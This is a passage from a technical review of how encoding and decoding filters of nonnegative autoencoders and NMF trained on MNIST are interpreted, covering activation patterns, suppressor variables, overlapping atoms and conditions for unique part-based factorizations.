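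Other results in the same paper count against the explanation. The NNSAE has no negative weights and very local filters, yet it did slightly worse than the SAE after fine-tuning. On NORB, a set of toy photographs, Hosseini-Asl and colleagues found that the NCAE's filters captured edges while the SAE's and NNSAE's were more holistic. After fine-tuning, the NCAE's accuracy was 87.76%, the SAE's was 87.26%, and the denoising autoencoder's was 88.11%, which isn't significantly different from the NCAE's. If distinct parts in the first layer were the main cause of good classification, one would expect the NCAE to have a clearer advantage on these images.

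The NCAE had its large lead before fine-tuning, but the printed filters come from after it, when the labels had already changed the weights. When Hosseini-Asl and colleagues penalized only the negative weights in the softmax layer during fine-tuning, 5.76% of the first-layer weights became negative. To connect the filters to the early lead, they would need to show the filters from before fine-tuning.

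One could test the explanation by training many networks with the same architecture but different penalty strengths, measuring the filters' sparseness and spread, and checking whether those measures predict accuracy among networks with similar reconstruction error. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues ran part of this test on images of faces. They raised the NCAE's penalty from 0.003 to 0.3 and found that the filters broke up into smaller parts, but they don't report how accuracy changed.

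### The same visual verdict, 30 points apart

*Learning a Deep Part-based Representation by Preserving Data Distribution* introduces DPNE, a method that starts from a stack of NCAEs and trains it further. An added term in the cost function keeps digits that are close in pixel space close in the code. The encoder's successive layers have 500, 500, 2,000 and 10 units. To measure the quality of the final code, the researchers cluster the digits without using the labels, then check how well the clusters match the ten digit classes.

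The paper shows 250 of each model's 500 first-layer filters, selected at random. It describes the SAE's filters as hard to interpret and those of the NCAE and DPNE as easier to interpret, because they have fewer dark pixels and appear to contain the basic components of digits.

| Method | Visual verdict on its filters | Clustering accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | – | 53.2 |
| SAE | Not interpretable | 60.9 |
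| NCAE | Basic components | 65.6 |
| DPNE | Basic components | 96.1 |

The NCAE and DPNE get the same verdict when judged by their filters, although their clustering accuracies differ by 30.5 points, while the SAE and NCAE get opposite verdicts and differ by only 4.7 points. This isn't surprising, because the filters show only the first layer of a four-layer encoder, and the clusters depend on the ten units in its last layer. The added term in DPNE's cost function can change the later layers a great deal without much visible effect on the first.

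The NCAE had a higher clustering accuracy than the SAE on all five datasets in the paper, three of images and two of text, so its advantage isn't confined to digits. Its advantage in reconstruction was much smaller than in Hosseini-Asl and colleagues' comparison, where the SAE's error with 196 units was four times the NCAE's. Here, with 500 first-layer units, the SAE's error was about 16% higher (3.53 against 3.05). The larger layer may explain some of the change. Like Ayinde and Zurada's paper, this one prints the reconstruction cost without the factor of ½, which would again weaken the decay relative to the reconstruction error.

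### Newer studies still argue from the pictures

Recent examples come mostly from related methods or other kinds of data. In *Audible Networks*, Burred and Cella (2025) train nonnegative autoencoders to split recorded sounds into components, so that each decoding filter is a spectrum and each activation is a volume curve. They chose their training algorithm and cost function by looking at plots of these filters and activations. Their evidence is better than a typical grid of digit filters in one respect. They built the test sound themselves from two series of trumpet notes and a series of noise bursts, so they knew what the network should find, and it recovered the three volume curves. They can also check each component by listening to it on its own, without relying on a plot.

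*Identification of NMF by choosing maximum-volume basis vectors* (2026) compares two kinds of NMF on 2,429 small face photographs. It describes one set of 49 basis images as sparser and closer to intuitive facial parts, and supports the comparison with the volume that the basis images span. The favored method is designed to maximize that volume, so a larger value confirms that training worked, much as fewer dark pixels do for the NCAE, but isn't independent evidence for the claim about facial parts.

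Oursland also uses the appearance of filters to explain accuracy on MNIST, but his filters look like whole digits, whereas Hosseini-Asl and colleagues credited better classification to strokes. A simple classifier reached 93.4% accuracy with his decoder-free network, which has 64 encoding filters, compared with 90.3% with an SAE. He attributes the gap to the filters being organized by digit class. Either explanation might be right for its own network, but together they show how easy it is to find an explanation in the filter images after seeing the scores.

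In Oursland's comparison, the decoder-free network classified digits better than the SAE but reconstructed them worse, with an error of 0.143 against 0.026. If his pixels run from 0 to 1, an error of 0.143 is worse than a blank image would give. He expected a poor result, because he never trained this network to reconstruct and reused its encoding weights as a decoder. Its classification result is also less impressive next to the raw pixels, which he says give about 92% accuracy. The decoder-free network, which had the clearer filters, improved on that by about 1.4 points, and the SAE fell below it.

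Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, show the filters and also test whether the same features recur when training starts from a different random seed. They trained SAEs with 1,568 hidden units on MNIST, with and without a penalty on the size of the weights. They counted a feature as shared between two networks if its encoding and decoding filters both closely matched those of a single feature in the other network (cosine similarity above 0.7). The shared features looked like clean strokes and curves, while randomly chosen ones looked noisy. This gives some support to judging features by looking at their filters, since the features that look meaningful are also more likely to recur.

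Few features recur across runs. In networks with fixed-length atoms and decoders that started as copies of their encoders, under 2% of features had a close match in another run when there was no weight penalty. With a penalty on squared weights, 22.5% of the features still in use had one, which was the best case. Under a looser criterion, the penalty reduced recurrence. The share of all features with at least one similar atom in another network fell from 48% to 43%, probably in part because the penalty left many units unused.

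Earlier comparisons of nonnegative autoencoders could have included the same test with little extra work, since Hosseini-Asl et al. and Ayinde and Zurada had already trained ten networks per method to measure accuracy. *Nonnegative matrix factorization and the principle of the common cause* (2025) tests NMF's basis images similarly, by changing the seed and adding noise to the data, on the grounds that it is otherwise unclear what the features are and why they are useful.

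## Reading encoding filters and decoding filters

Even a filter that reappears in every training run is easy to misread, because the same shape means different things in a decoder and an encoder. A decoding filter shows what a unit adds to the output, while an encoding filter shows how the network computes the unit's activation, which can include subtracting the effect of ink that came from something else. Some of the encoding filter's weights may therefore be on pixels unrelated to what the unit represents.

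### Weights that are there to cancel something

The standard account of this problem comes from brain imaging. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, start with two sensors. The first records a signal of interest $s$ plus a disturbance $d$, such as a heartbeat. The second records only the disturbance:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

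The best linear filter for $s$ is $(1, -1)$, because $x_1 - x_2 = s$. Its two weights are equally large, even though the second sensor does not contain $s$ and serves only to show how much to subtract from the first.

The same thing can happen with digits. Suppose two strokes cross at pixel 1 and only the second continues to pixel 2. A unit can then measure the first stroke by using a positive weight at pixel 1 and a negative weight at pixel 2. Its output is the same however dark the second stroke is, though someone looking at the filter might say that the unit represents "ink here and no ink there".

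A filter can cancel noise without negative weights. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, two classes differ only in the average reading of the first sensor, and the noise in the two sensors is negatively correlated. Adding the second reading to the first then cancels some of the noise, and the best filter is proportional to $(1, 2)$. The correlation with the class is 0.83 for the first sensor, 0.04 for the second, and 0.92 for the filter's output. So a filter with no negative weights can put its largest weight on an input that is almost uncorrelated with the class. A nonnegative autoencoder could do the same with pixels, so a filter without dark pixels may still have bright pixels that don't belong to the part.

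Sparse filters can also mislead. Haufe and colleagues simulated an 8×8 grid of sensors, with a signal that reached two patches of the grid and a much stronger disturbance that overlapped one of those patches. They trained linear classifiers on 100 such datasets and measured how well each filter matched the true map of the signal.

| What they compared with the true map | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Filter, no weight penalty | 0.44 |
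| Filter, L1 penalty (sparse) | 0.65 |
| Filter, L2 penalty (weight decay) | 0.76 |
| Activation patterns computed from these filters | 0.96 to 0.99 |

The sparse filter was a worse map of the signal than the one trained with weight decay. All the filters also had large weights, mostly negative, in a corner that the disturbance reached and the signal didn't. These weights were very stable across datasets, so checking whether they recur would not have revealed that they lay outside the signal.

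Blanking out inputs one at a time doesn't identify the ones that only cancel noise either. Without the second sensor, the filter's output is $s + d$ instead of $s$, so performance drops and the sensor looks important. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives exact results for a similar pair of inputs with correlated noise. The weights, a test that removes each input and a test that shuffles its values all gave nonzero importance to the input without the signal, while the activation pattern gave it exactly zero.

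### From filters to activation patterns

An activation pattern shows how each pixel varies together with a unit's output. To compute it, Haufe and colleagues put the encoding filters in the columns of a matrix $W$ (the transpose of $W_1$), so that the outputs are $\hat s = W^\top x$. They then describe the image in terms of those outputs,

$$x = A\hat s + \varepsilon,$$

where column $j$ of $A$ is the pattern of unit $j$ and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the outputs leave unexplained. Multiplying both sides by $\hat s^\top$ and averaging over the images gives $\Sigma_x W = A\,\Sigma_{\hat s}$, provided that $\varepsilon$ is uncorrelated with the outputs. Hence

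$$A = \Sigma_x W\,\Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1},$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the pixels and $\Sigma_{\hat s}$ that of the outputs. For a single unit, this reduces to the covariance of each pixel with the output, divided by the variance of the output. Applied to the two sensors, the formula turns the filter $(1,-1)$ into the pattern $(1,0)$, which correctly leaves out the second sensor.

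The result assumes that the outputs are linear in the pixels, that all averages are zero (which subtracting the means ensures), and that no unit's output is a linear combination of the others'. Two exact copies of a unit would break the last condition, as would a unit whose output never changes. Haufe and colleagues prove that some $A$ always satisfies the condition on $\varepsilon$. This condition determines which variation is attributed to the units, but it doesn't guarantee that the units correspond to anything real. If a unit's output mixes two strokes, its pattern will show the mixture.

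The conversion needs the data as well as the weights. If two pixels vary independently with equal variance, the filter $(1,-1)$ has the pattern $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, and the unit does track ink at one pixel and its absence at the other. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that in models generally, the same weights can mean entirely different things depending on how the inputs are correlated. A grid of encoding filters doesn't show those correlations.

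Patterns also lack the speckled border that random starting weights leave in an encoding filter, because a pixel that is blank in every image has zero covariance with everything. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, saw a related difference in an MNIST classifier with 200 hidden ReLU units. The network's gradient, which is made up of its weights, was nonzero over the whole image, while the patterns they learned from the data were concentrated in the center, where the digits differ.

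In an autoencoder, the atoms may already be activation patterns. Haufe and colleagues note that their formula also gives the $A$ that best reconstructs the images, in the least-squares sense, from a fixed set of outputs. A linear decoder solves the same problem in training. If an autoencoder has separate encoding and decoding weights, a linear output and no penalty or constraint on the decoder, its atoms at the end of training should equal the patterns computed for all units together. Weight decay, sign constraints, tied weights and a sigmoid output each break this equality. The patterns for the SAE, NCAE and NNSAE are therefore worth computing and drawing next to the atoms.

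### Sigmoid and ReLU units

Most hidden units aren't linear, but the conversion still applies exactly to a unit's weighted sum, before the sigmoid or ReLU. The bias makes no difference, because adding a constant doesn't change a covariance. But the weighted sum also varies among images for which the unit is practically off, so the method produces a pattern even for a unit whose bias keeps it off for every digit.

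For nonlinear models, Haufe and colleagues suggest regressing the data on the outputs themselves. With activations $h_j$, the pattern of one unit is then

$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, h_j)}{\mathrm{Var}(h_j)}.$$

If the unit is always either off (0) or fully on (1), this is the average image when it is on minus the average image when it is off. The difference is easy to compute and explain, but because it uses averages, a unit that turns on for two quite different shapes gets a blend of both.

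Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, extended the argument to deep networks with ReLU units. They divide the input into the signal, which carries the information about the output, and the distractor, which is the rest. In their two-input example, the signal lies along $(1,0)$ and the distractor along $(1,1)$, so the filter is again $(1,-1)$. If the distractor moves to $(1, 0.5)$ and the signal doesn't change, the filter has to become $(1,-2)$ to keep canceling the distractor. The filter's direction thus depends mostly on the distractor. When there is no structured distractor, the smallest filter that recovers the signal points along the signal, so the filter can be read directly.

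A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its weighted sum $y$ is negative, so its filter only has to cancel distractors on the images that turn it on. Kindermans and colleagues therefore compute a separate pattern for those images:

$$a_+ = \frac{E_+[xy] - E_+[x]\,E[y]}{w^\top\big(E_+[xy] - E_+[x]\,E[y]\big)}.$$

Here $E_+$ is the average over images with $y>0$, and $E$ is the average over all images. The denominator is a single number that sets the scale.

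They also propose a way to measure how good a pattern is. They use the pattern to estimate the signal in each image, subtract the estimate, and check how well a linear regression can still predict the unit's output from what remains. If the pattern is good, the regression predicts poorly. They ran this test on VGG-16, a network that classifies photographs. In the first layer, using the filters as patterns removed some of the information about the outputs. In higher layers, the filters did hardly better than random directions. Patterns learned from data did much better than the filters throughout, and in the fully connected layers the separate ReLU pattern worked best.

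The units in a small MNIST autoencoder take pixels directly as input, as in VGG-16's first layer, but each unit responds to the whole image, as in the last layers. It's hard to tell from these results how closely the autoencoder's filters should match its patterns, but running the same test on 196 units would take little compute.

Extending patterns to whole networks is less well supported. Kindermans and colleagues use a version called PatternAttribution to explain a deep network's decision. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found that several methods, including PatternAttribution, give explanations that don't depend on the weights of later layers. This doesn't affect the pattern of a unit in a single hidden layer. For an encoder several layers deep, a newer option is PatternLocal, which fits a linear model around one input and converts that model's weights into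 a pattern. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) introduced it in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. They report that it highlighted fewer irrelevant inputs than other methods on a benchmark with known answers.

### Two parts that share a pixel

A three-pixel example shows why additive parts can need subtraction in the encoder. Let the parts be $a = (1,1,0)$ and $b = (0,1,1)$, which overlap in the middle. An image with an amount $s_a$ of the first part and $s_b$ of the second is

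$$x = s_a a + s_b b = (s_a,\; s_a + s_b,\; s_b).$$

A linear decoder with the atoms $a$ and $b$ draws every such image perfectly, without any negative weights. The encoder has a harder job. To return $s_a$ whatever $s_b$ is, its filter must satisfy $w\cdot a = 1$ and $w\cdot b = 0$. The solutions are $w = (1-t,\; t,\; -t)$ for any number $t$, and the one with the smallest weights overall has $t = \tfrac13$:

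$$w = \tfrac13(2,\,1,\,-1).$$

The negative weight is on the third pixel, which isn't in $a$. Ink there shows how much of $b$ is present, and so how much of the middle pixel's ink to discount.

Another exact encoder comes from setting $t=0$, which gives $(1,0,0)$. It has no negative weights and works because the first pixel belongs to $a$ alone. On images made from these two parts, both filters give identical activations, so the choice between them depends on the penalty. The squared weights add up to 2/3 for the signed filter and to 1 for the single-pixel filter, so ordinary weight decay is lower for the signed filter. The NCAE's penalty counts only negative weights, so it is lower for the single-pixel filter. Two networks could therefore represent the same part equally well and have encoding filters that look nothing alike.

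Adding a third part, $c = (1,0,1)$, leaves $a$ with no pixel of its own, and the only exact linear encoder for $a$ is now $\tfrac12(1,1,-1)$. In general, a nonnegative filter gives zero response to a part only if it has zero weight on every pixel of that part, so a nonnegative linear encoder can isolate a part only if the part has a pixel that no other part uses. With 196 atoms of about 20 pixels each, spread over a box of 400 pixels, an average pixel would belong to about ten atoms, so few atoms would have a pixel of their own.

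A part-based representation is a property of the decoder, so dark patches in an encoding filter are not evidence against one. An SAE with signed encoding filters could in principle have purely additive decoder atoms.

With tied weights, the encoding filter for $a$ is $a$ itself. The table compares it with the signed filter and also shows the tied unit with a bias of −1 and a ReLU.

| Image | Pixels | Signed filter | Tied filter | Tied filter with bias and ReLU |
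|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| $b$ | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $b$, twice as dark | (0, 2, 2) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| $a$ and $b$, ink adds up | (1, 2, 1) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| $a$ and $b$, ink stops at 1 | (1, 1, 1) | 0.67 | 2 | 1 |

The tied filter responds to $b$, and a dark enough $b$ activates it as much as $a$ does. The bias keeps it inactive for an ordinary $b$, but can't do so for every $b$ because it subtracts a fixed amount while the overlap grows with the darkness of $b$. A nonnegative encoder is easier to read because more ink can never lower the activation, but for the same reason it can't cancel overlap.

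The last row shows what happens where two pen strokes cross. The ink in a scan doesn't sum there, because a pixel can't be darker than full ink. The tied unit with a bias gives the right answer, while the signed filter is a third too low. Nonnegative filters may thus cope better with real handwriting than the additive model suggests, at least where pixels are close to either blank or full ink.

Activation patterns reveal what the filters hide. If $s_a$ and $s_b$ are uncorrelated and vary equally, the three filters for $a$ have these patterns:

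| Encoding filter | Output | Activation pattern |
|---|---|---|
| $(2, 1, -1)/3$ | $s_a$ | (1, 1, 0) |
| $(1, 0, 0)$ | $s_a$ | (1, 1, 0) |
| $(1, 1, 0)$ | $2s_a + s_b$ | (0.4, 0.6, 0.2) |

Only one filter looks exactly like the part, but its pattern includes the third pixel because the unit partly measures $b$. The other filters all look different from the part, but their patterns match it.

Correlated parts complicate this. If $s_a$ and $s_b$ have a correlation of 0.5, even a perfect encoder for $a$ has the single-unit pattern $(1, 1.5, 0.5)$, because $b$ tends to appear with $a$. Parts of digits are strongly correlated, so a unit for the upper loop of an 8 would probably have the lower loop in its pattern too. Computing the patterns for all units together separates the parts if other units account for $b$.

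Doing that for the two tied units gives the joint patterns $(2,1,-1)/3$ and $(-1,1,2)/3$, so the best linear decoder has negative weights even though the encoders are nonnegative. The subtraction has moved from the encoder to the decoder. With linear units and no private pixels, exact reconstruction requires subtraction in at least one of them.

Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, show how weight decay affects the relation between encoding and decoding filters in linear autoencoders. Without a penalty, a trained encoder is the pseudoinverse of its decoder, which for the atoms $a$ and $b$ gives exactly the signed filters above. With equal weight decay on both matrices, the encoder is the decoder's transpose, so each encoding filter equals its atom even without tying. Such a network can reconstruct accurately only if its atoms are nearly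 orthogonal, and nonnegative atoms are orthogonal only if they share no pixels. This may be another reason why the NNSAE, which is tied and nonnegative, learns such small filters, although the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it because of its sigmoid units.

Another solution is to subtract during encoding. NMF searches for the code, and the MP-SAE removes each atom's contribution before choosing the next. Costa and colleagues point out that theory guarantees one-pass encoding only when no two atoms overlap much. On the image $2a + b$, one pass with tied filters and atoms of length 1 gives 2.5 of $a$ and 2 of $b$. The MP-SAE gives 2.5 and 0.75 after two steps, closer to the correct 2 and 1.

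### The input that excites a unit most

Some people read an encoding filter as showing the image that most activates the unit. The UFLDL result, which follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, supports this reading when inputs are limited to length at most 1, since the weighted sum is then largest at $x = w/\|w\|$.

Real MNIST images are limited differently, with every pixel between 0 and 1. Each pixel then contributes $w_i x_i$ regardless of the others, so the sum is largest when every pixel with a positive weight is fully on and every pixel with a negative weight is off, however small those weights are. For $w = (0.9,\; 0.05,\; -0.4)$, the two limits give the following.

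| Limit | Most exciting input | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Length at most 1 | (0.91, 0.05, −0.41) | 0.99 |
| Each pixel from 0 to 1 | (1, 1, 0) | 0.95 |

The inputs differ most at the second pixel, which is nearly blank in one and fully white in the other, although it adds only 0.05 to the sum. So weights too faint to notice in a filter image produce pixels as bright as any others. The first input also contains a negative pixel, which no scan has.

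Rescaling the first input doesn't make it realistic. The average squared pixel value is 0.11, so a typical digit has a length of about 9. A filter spread evenly over 20 pixels would need pixel values of about 2 to reach that length.

Neither input has to look like a digit, because both come from a search over all possible images that doesn't favor likely ones. If an encoding filter still contains random starting weights, about half of its 784 weights are positive. The most exciting image then has nearly 400 white pixels, compared with about 150 in a digit. For an NCAE unit, these would include border pixels where no digit ever has ink. If all of a filter's weights are slightly positive, the most exciting image is a solid white square.

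The input that maximizes a filter's response sometimes matches the part. With pixels between 0 and 1, the filter $(2,1,-1)/3$ responds most to $(1,1,0)$, which is $a$. But Haufe and colleagues' filter $(1,2)$ responds most to $(1,1)$, even though only the first input carries the signal. The weights give the direction in which the output rises fastest, which need not be the direction in which the data vary, as Kindermans and colleagues note. This difference can also make optimized images unreliable guides to the units of much larger networks.

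### Overlap between atoms trained on MNIST

Atoms learned from real digits do overlap a great deal. Luther and Seung (2022), in *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions*, trained 784 atoms of length 1 on 50,000 MNIST digits, using sparse coding in the style of Olshausen and Field. Their model has no encoder. For each digit $x$, an iterative search finds the code $r$ that minimizes

$$\tfrac12\|x - Dr\|^2 + \lambda \|r\|_1,$$

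where the columns of $D$ are the atoms and $\lambda$ sets the sparsity. For the first digit in the dataset, 122 atoms were active. The most similar pairs among them had an inner product of about 0.6, where 0 would mean no overlap and 1 would mean identical atoms.

Although the model has no encoding filters, one can work out what they would be for a given digit. If $D_+$ contains the active atoms and $s_+$ the signs of their activations, the active part of the code is

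$$r_+ = (D_+^\top D_+)^{-1}\big(D_+^\top x - \lambda s_+\big).$$

The rows of $(D_+^\top D_+)^{-1}D_+^\top$ do the work of encoding filters, and they depend on which atoms are active. In the three-pixel example, the filter for $a$ changes as other parts join in:

| Active atoms | Effective encoding filter for $a$ |
|---|---|
| $a$ | $(1, 1, 0)/2$ |
| $a$ and $b$ | $(2, 1, -1)/3$ |
| $a$, $b$ and $c$ | $(1, 1, -1)/2$ |

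The atom is the same in every row, but the weight on the third pixel changes from 0 to −1/3 to −1/2. In a code like this, no single picture can show how a unit computes its activation.

Overlap also makes activations touchy. Suppose a digit changes by a small amount $\epsilon$ along one active atom, $d_1$. That atom's activation changes by $\epsilon$ and the others stay put, so the code changes exactly as much as the image. Now suppose the digit changes by $\epsilon(d_1 - d_2)$, where $d_2$ is another active atom. One activation rises by $\epsilon$ and the other falls by $\epsilon$, but the change in the image is small if the atoms are similar. The ratio of the two changes is

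$$\frac{\|\Delta r\|}{\|\Delta x\|} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - d_1\cdot d_2}},$$

or about 1.6 for an overlap of 0.6. Combinations of many atoms can cancel more completely than any pair. For the same digit, the most sensitive direction had a ratio of 6.33, which a single pair could only reach with an overlap of 0.975.

On MNIST, the difference between two similar atoms often looks like a stroke shifted slightly to one side. This helps explain why Luther and Seung found, at all five sparsity levels they tried, that slightly warping a digit changed its code more, relative to the size of the change in pixels, than moving it toward a different digit did. The hidden layer of a network trained to classify digits showed the opposite. The sparse codes' sensitivity to warping also made them worse than raw pixels for a classifier that labels each digit by its nearest neighbor.

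Someone labeling units therefore can't determine what a unit's activation measures just from seeing that its atom is shaped like a stroke. If two atoms show nearly the same stroke a pixel apart, moving the stroke in the input by a fraction of a pixel can shift activation from one unit to the other, even though the amount of stroke is unchanged. The two activations together may indicate a vertical stroke in roughly that place, but either one alone is a much less stable indicator.

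An ordinary autoencoder has fixed encoding filters, so Luther and Seung's formulas don't carry over directly, but its atoms can overlap just as much. Once every atom is scaled to length 1, the entries of $D^\top D$ give the overlap between each pair. Drawing each atom beside its three or four closest neighbors then shows which units have to be interpreted together.

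## Deciding whether the visible parts are parts of the data

If two overlapping atoms can split one stroke between them in several ways, a whole set of atoms may be able to divide up the digits in several ways too. MNIST labels the digit in each image but doesn't list its strokes, so we can't use it to check which division is right. For *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022), Vu Thanh, Gillis and Lecron had to build artificial data to test how often NMF recovers the true factors of a dataset, because MNIST has no true factors to compare with. Any claim that a network found the strokes in MNIST therefore rests on indirect evidence.

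### Different parts can fit equally well

NMF approximates the data as $X \approx WH$. For any invertible matrix $A$ with one row and one column per basis image,

$$WH = (WA)(A^{-1}H).$$

If neither $WA$ nor $A^{-1}H$ has a negative entry, these matrices form another NMF of the same data with the same error. This is harmless if $A$ only reorders or rescales the basis images, but other choices of $A$ change what the images look like.

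A dataset might have three images with two pixels each: (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 1). Its basis images could be the single pixels (1, 0) and (0, 1), or the blends (2, 1) and (1, 2).

| Image | Amounts of (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Amounts of (2, 1) and (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| (1, 2) | 1 and 2 | 0 and 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1/3 and 1/3 |

Both fits are exact, and so is every pair $(1, s)$ and $(t, 1)$ with $s$ and $t$ between 0 and ½. The single pixels are the sparser basis images, but the blends give the sparser codes. A penalty on dense filters would therefore favor the single pixels, and a penalty on dense activations would favor the blends, without any evidence from the data. Restrictions on an autoencoder's encoder can also favor one answer. To use the blends as atoms, a linear encoder needs the filters $(2,-1)/3$ and $(-1,2)/3$, so an encoder without negative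 weights has to use the single pixels, and its clean one-pixel parts would come from that restriction.

Adding the images (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the dataset would settle the matter, because no nonnegative mixture of the blends has a blank pixel. More generally, Donoho and Stodden (2003), in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, point out that many factorizations exist whenever every pixel of every image is above zero. MNIST digits are mostly blank, so they escape this argument, but having some zeros isn't enough. Vu Thanh and colleagues give an example with six images of six pixels, which two different sets of three basis images reproduce exactly. If the six pixels are arranged in a ring, each basis image is an arc of four neighboring pixels:

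| Set | Where the three arcs run | Ink along each arc |
|---|---|---|
| First | Pixels 1 to 4, 3 to 6, and 5 around to 2 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| Second | Pixels 2 to 5, 4 around to 1, and 6 around to 3 | 1, 3, 3, 1 |

The arcs in the second set are one pixel further around than those in the first. Both sets are sparse, local and nonnegative, and the data can't show where one arc ends and the next begins. Filters that cut the curve of a 0 into arcs could have the same problem.

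One cause of non-uniqueness is easy to look for in a trained NMF. Suppose that every pixel with ink in basis image $w_1$ also has ink in $w_2$, as with a short stroke inside a longer one. Then for a small enough $\epsilon$, $w_2 - \epsilon w_1$ is still nonnegative, and

$$h_1w_1 + h_2w_2 = (h_1 + \epsilon h_2)\,w_1 + h_2\,(w_2 - \epsilon w_1),$$

so the longer stroke can give up some of its ink without any change in the reconstructions. The same thing happens with codes. If every digit that uses $w_1$ also uses $w_2$, then $w_1$ can absorb some of $w_2$. Vu Thanh and colleagues note that a factorization can be unique only if it has no nested pairs of either kind.

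### Donoho and Stodden's conditions

Donoho and Stodden looked for conditions under which NMF has to find the right answer. They considered image libraries that show an object with several movable parts, each of which can take several positions, and set three rules:

- Every image is a sum of parts, in nonnegative amounts.
- For each part in each position, there is a pixel that has ink only when that part is in that position.
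- The library contains every combination of positions.

According to their theorem, an NMF with one basis image for each position of each part must recover the true basis images under these rules, though their order and scale may differ.

They tested this on Swimmer, a set of artificial 32×32-pixel images of a stick figure with a 12-pixel torso and four 6-pixel limbs. Each limb has four positions, which gives $4^4 = 256$ images. Lee and Seung's algorithm recovered all 16 limb positions, but several of the basis images also contained a ghost of the torso. The torso breaks the rules because it never changes. Every image with the left arm raised also has a torso, so the basis image for the raised arm can include some of the torso, just as in the nested case above. For example, if the basis images for all four left-arm positions included the full torso, every image would still contain the torso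 exactly once.

The theorem seems to need an exception for very small libraries. A figure with two limbs and two positions for each has four limb positions and four possible images. Four basis images could be the limb positions, but they could equally be the four whole images, each used only to reproduce itself. Both choices fit exactly and have no negative entries. Swimmer avoids this problem because 16 basis images can't store 256 whole ones.

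Handwritten digits don't satisfy any of the three rules:

- Ink doesn't add up where strokes cross, and strokes vary continuously in slant, thickness and place, so there is no short list of positions.
- In a set of 196 stroke-sized atoms, few would have a pixel of their own.
- People write only ten digits, in a limited range of styles. If a digit consisted of five parts with ten positions each, a complete library would need 100,000 images, and most of them wouldn't be digits.

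The third failure may matter most for claims about strokes. If two pieces of a digit nearly always occur together, the data contain little evidence about whether they are one part or two.

The rules are sufficient but not necessary, so NMF could still have a unique solution on MNIST. Vu Thanh and colleagues describe a weaker condition that also guarantees uniqueness for exact factorizations. It requires both the basis images and the codes to be "sufficiently scattered", which means roughly that they contain enough zeros, in varied enough places. Checking this fully is computationally intractable, so on MNIST they could test only a simpler condition that any sufficiently scattered matrix must meet. They think both are unlikely to be scattered enough in practice. Falling short wouldn't prove that other solutions exist, but no theorem shows that NMF must find the true parts of MNIST.

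### Images with known parts

Spratling (2006), in *Learning Image Components for Object Recognition*, objected that researchers had judged the parts found by NMF only subjectively, and tested NMF on images whose parts he knew. His standard images are 8×8 pixels and contain one-pixel-wide horizontal and vertical bars. Each of the 16 possible bars appears with probability 1/8. Where two bars cross, the pixel is no darker than the rest of the bars, as with pen strokes. He counted a bar as found if some basis image had at least twice as much weight on that bar as on any other, and if every pixel of the bar had more than the image's average weight.

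Spratling gave each method 32 basis images and averaged the results over 25 trials. With 100 training images, most of the eight NMF variants did poorly. Many of their basis images showed a bar with pixels missing, which Spratling calls random pieces of the true component. In a grid of digit filters, such fragments could easily pass for short strokes. Plain NMF generally succeeded when overlapping ink added up, or when horizontal and vertical bars never appeared together, so the crossings caused the failures. Even a small overlap is enough, since an average image has only two bars and a crossing pair shares one of its 15 pixels.

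Constraining the basis images to a Hoyer score of 0.5 raised the average number of bars found to 15.7 of 16. But this works only if the score suits the parts. Depending on the settings, the same algorithm could find every bar in every trial or none. Spratling then made one horizontal and one vertical bar nine pixels wide, and had vertical bars appear a quarter as often as horizontal ones. No NMF variant reliably found all the bars. His own network, in which active units block their preferred inputs from reaching other units, found all 16 in 18 of the 25 trials. A version of it without negative weights had trouble with the two wide bars, so nonnegativity made the results worse here.

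Spratling concludes that the face parts NMF finds are also arbitrary pieces of larger patterns. His evidence does not establish this. His own network learned whole-face prototypes from the same kind of photographs, but that could reflect the network's own bias. His results do show that a method can produce local, nonnegative, part-like images and still miss the parts that generated the data.

A similar test would be easy to run on the autoencoders trained on MNIST. One could draw known strokes of different lengths and frequencies on a 28×28 canvas, cap each pixel at full ink, and train the SAE, NNSAE and NCAE on the resulting images with their usual settings. If a model failed to recover the known strokes, there would be less reason to trust the strokes that appear in its filters on MNIST.

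Good reconstruction can't replace such a test. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of which were active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK design recovered 43% of the true directions. The other three recovered 7% to 9%, and almost all of the directions they found were among the most common. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none. Packing 3,200 directions into 100 dimensions is much harder than fitting 196 atoms to 784 pixels, so these percentages shouldn't carry over to MNIST.

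### When an autoencoder is a form of NMF

If an autoencoder were mathematically the same as NMF, the results about unique solutions would apply to it directly. Egendal, Brøndum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relation Between Autoencoders and Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, show that this is partly true of one simple kind. An autoencoder with linear units, nonnegative weights and no biases computes

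$$\hat X = XGH,$$

where $G$ and $H$ have no negative entries. This is convex NMF, a restricted form of NMF in which each basis image, a column of $XG$, has to be a nonnegative mixture of the training images.

On MNIST, that restriction would nearly rule out strokes. A nonnegative mixture of digits has ink wherever any of those digits does, so a basis image could be a short stroke only if some digit in the dataset was itself a short stroke.

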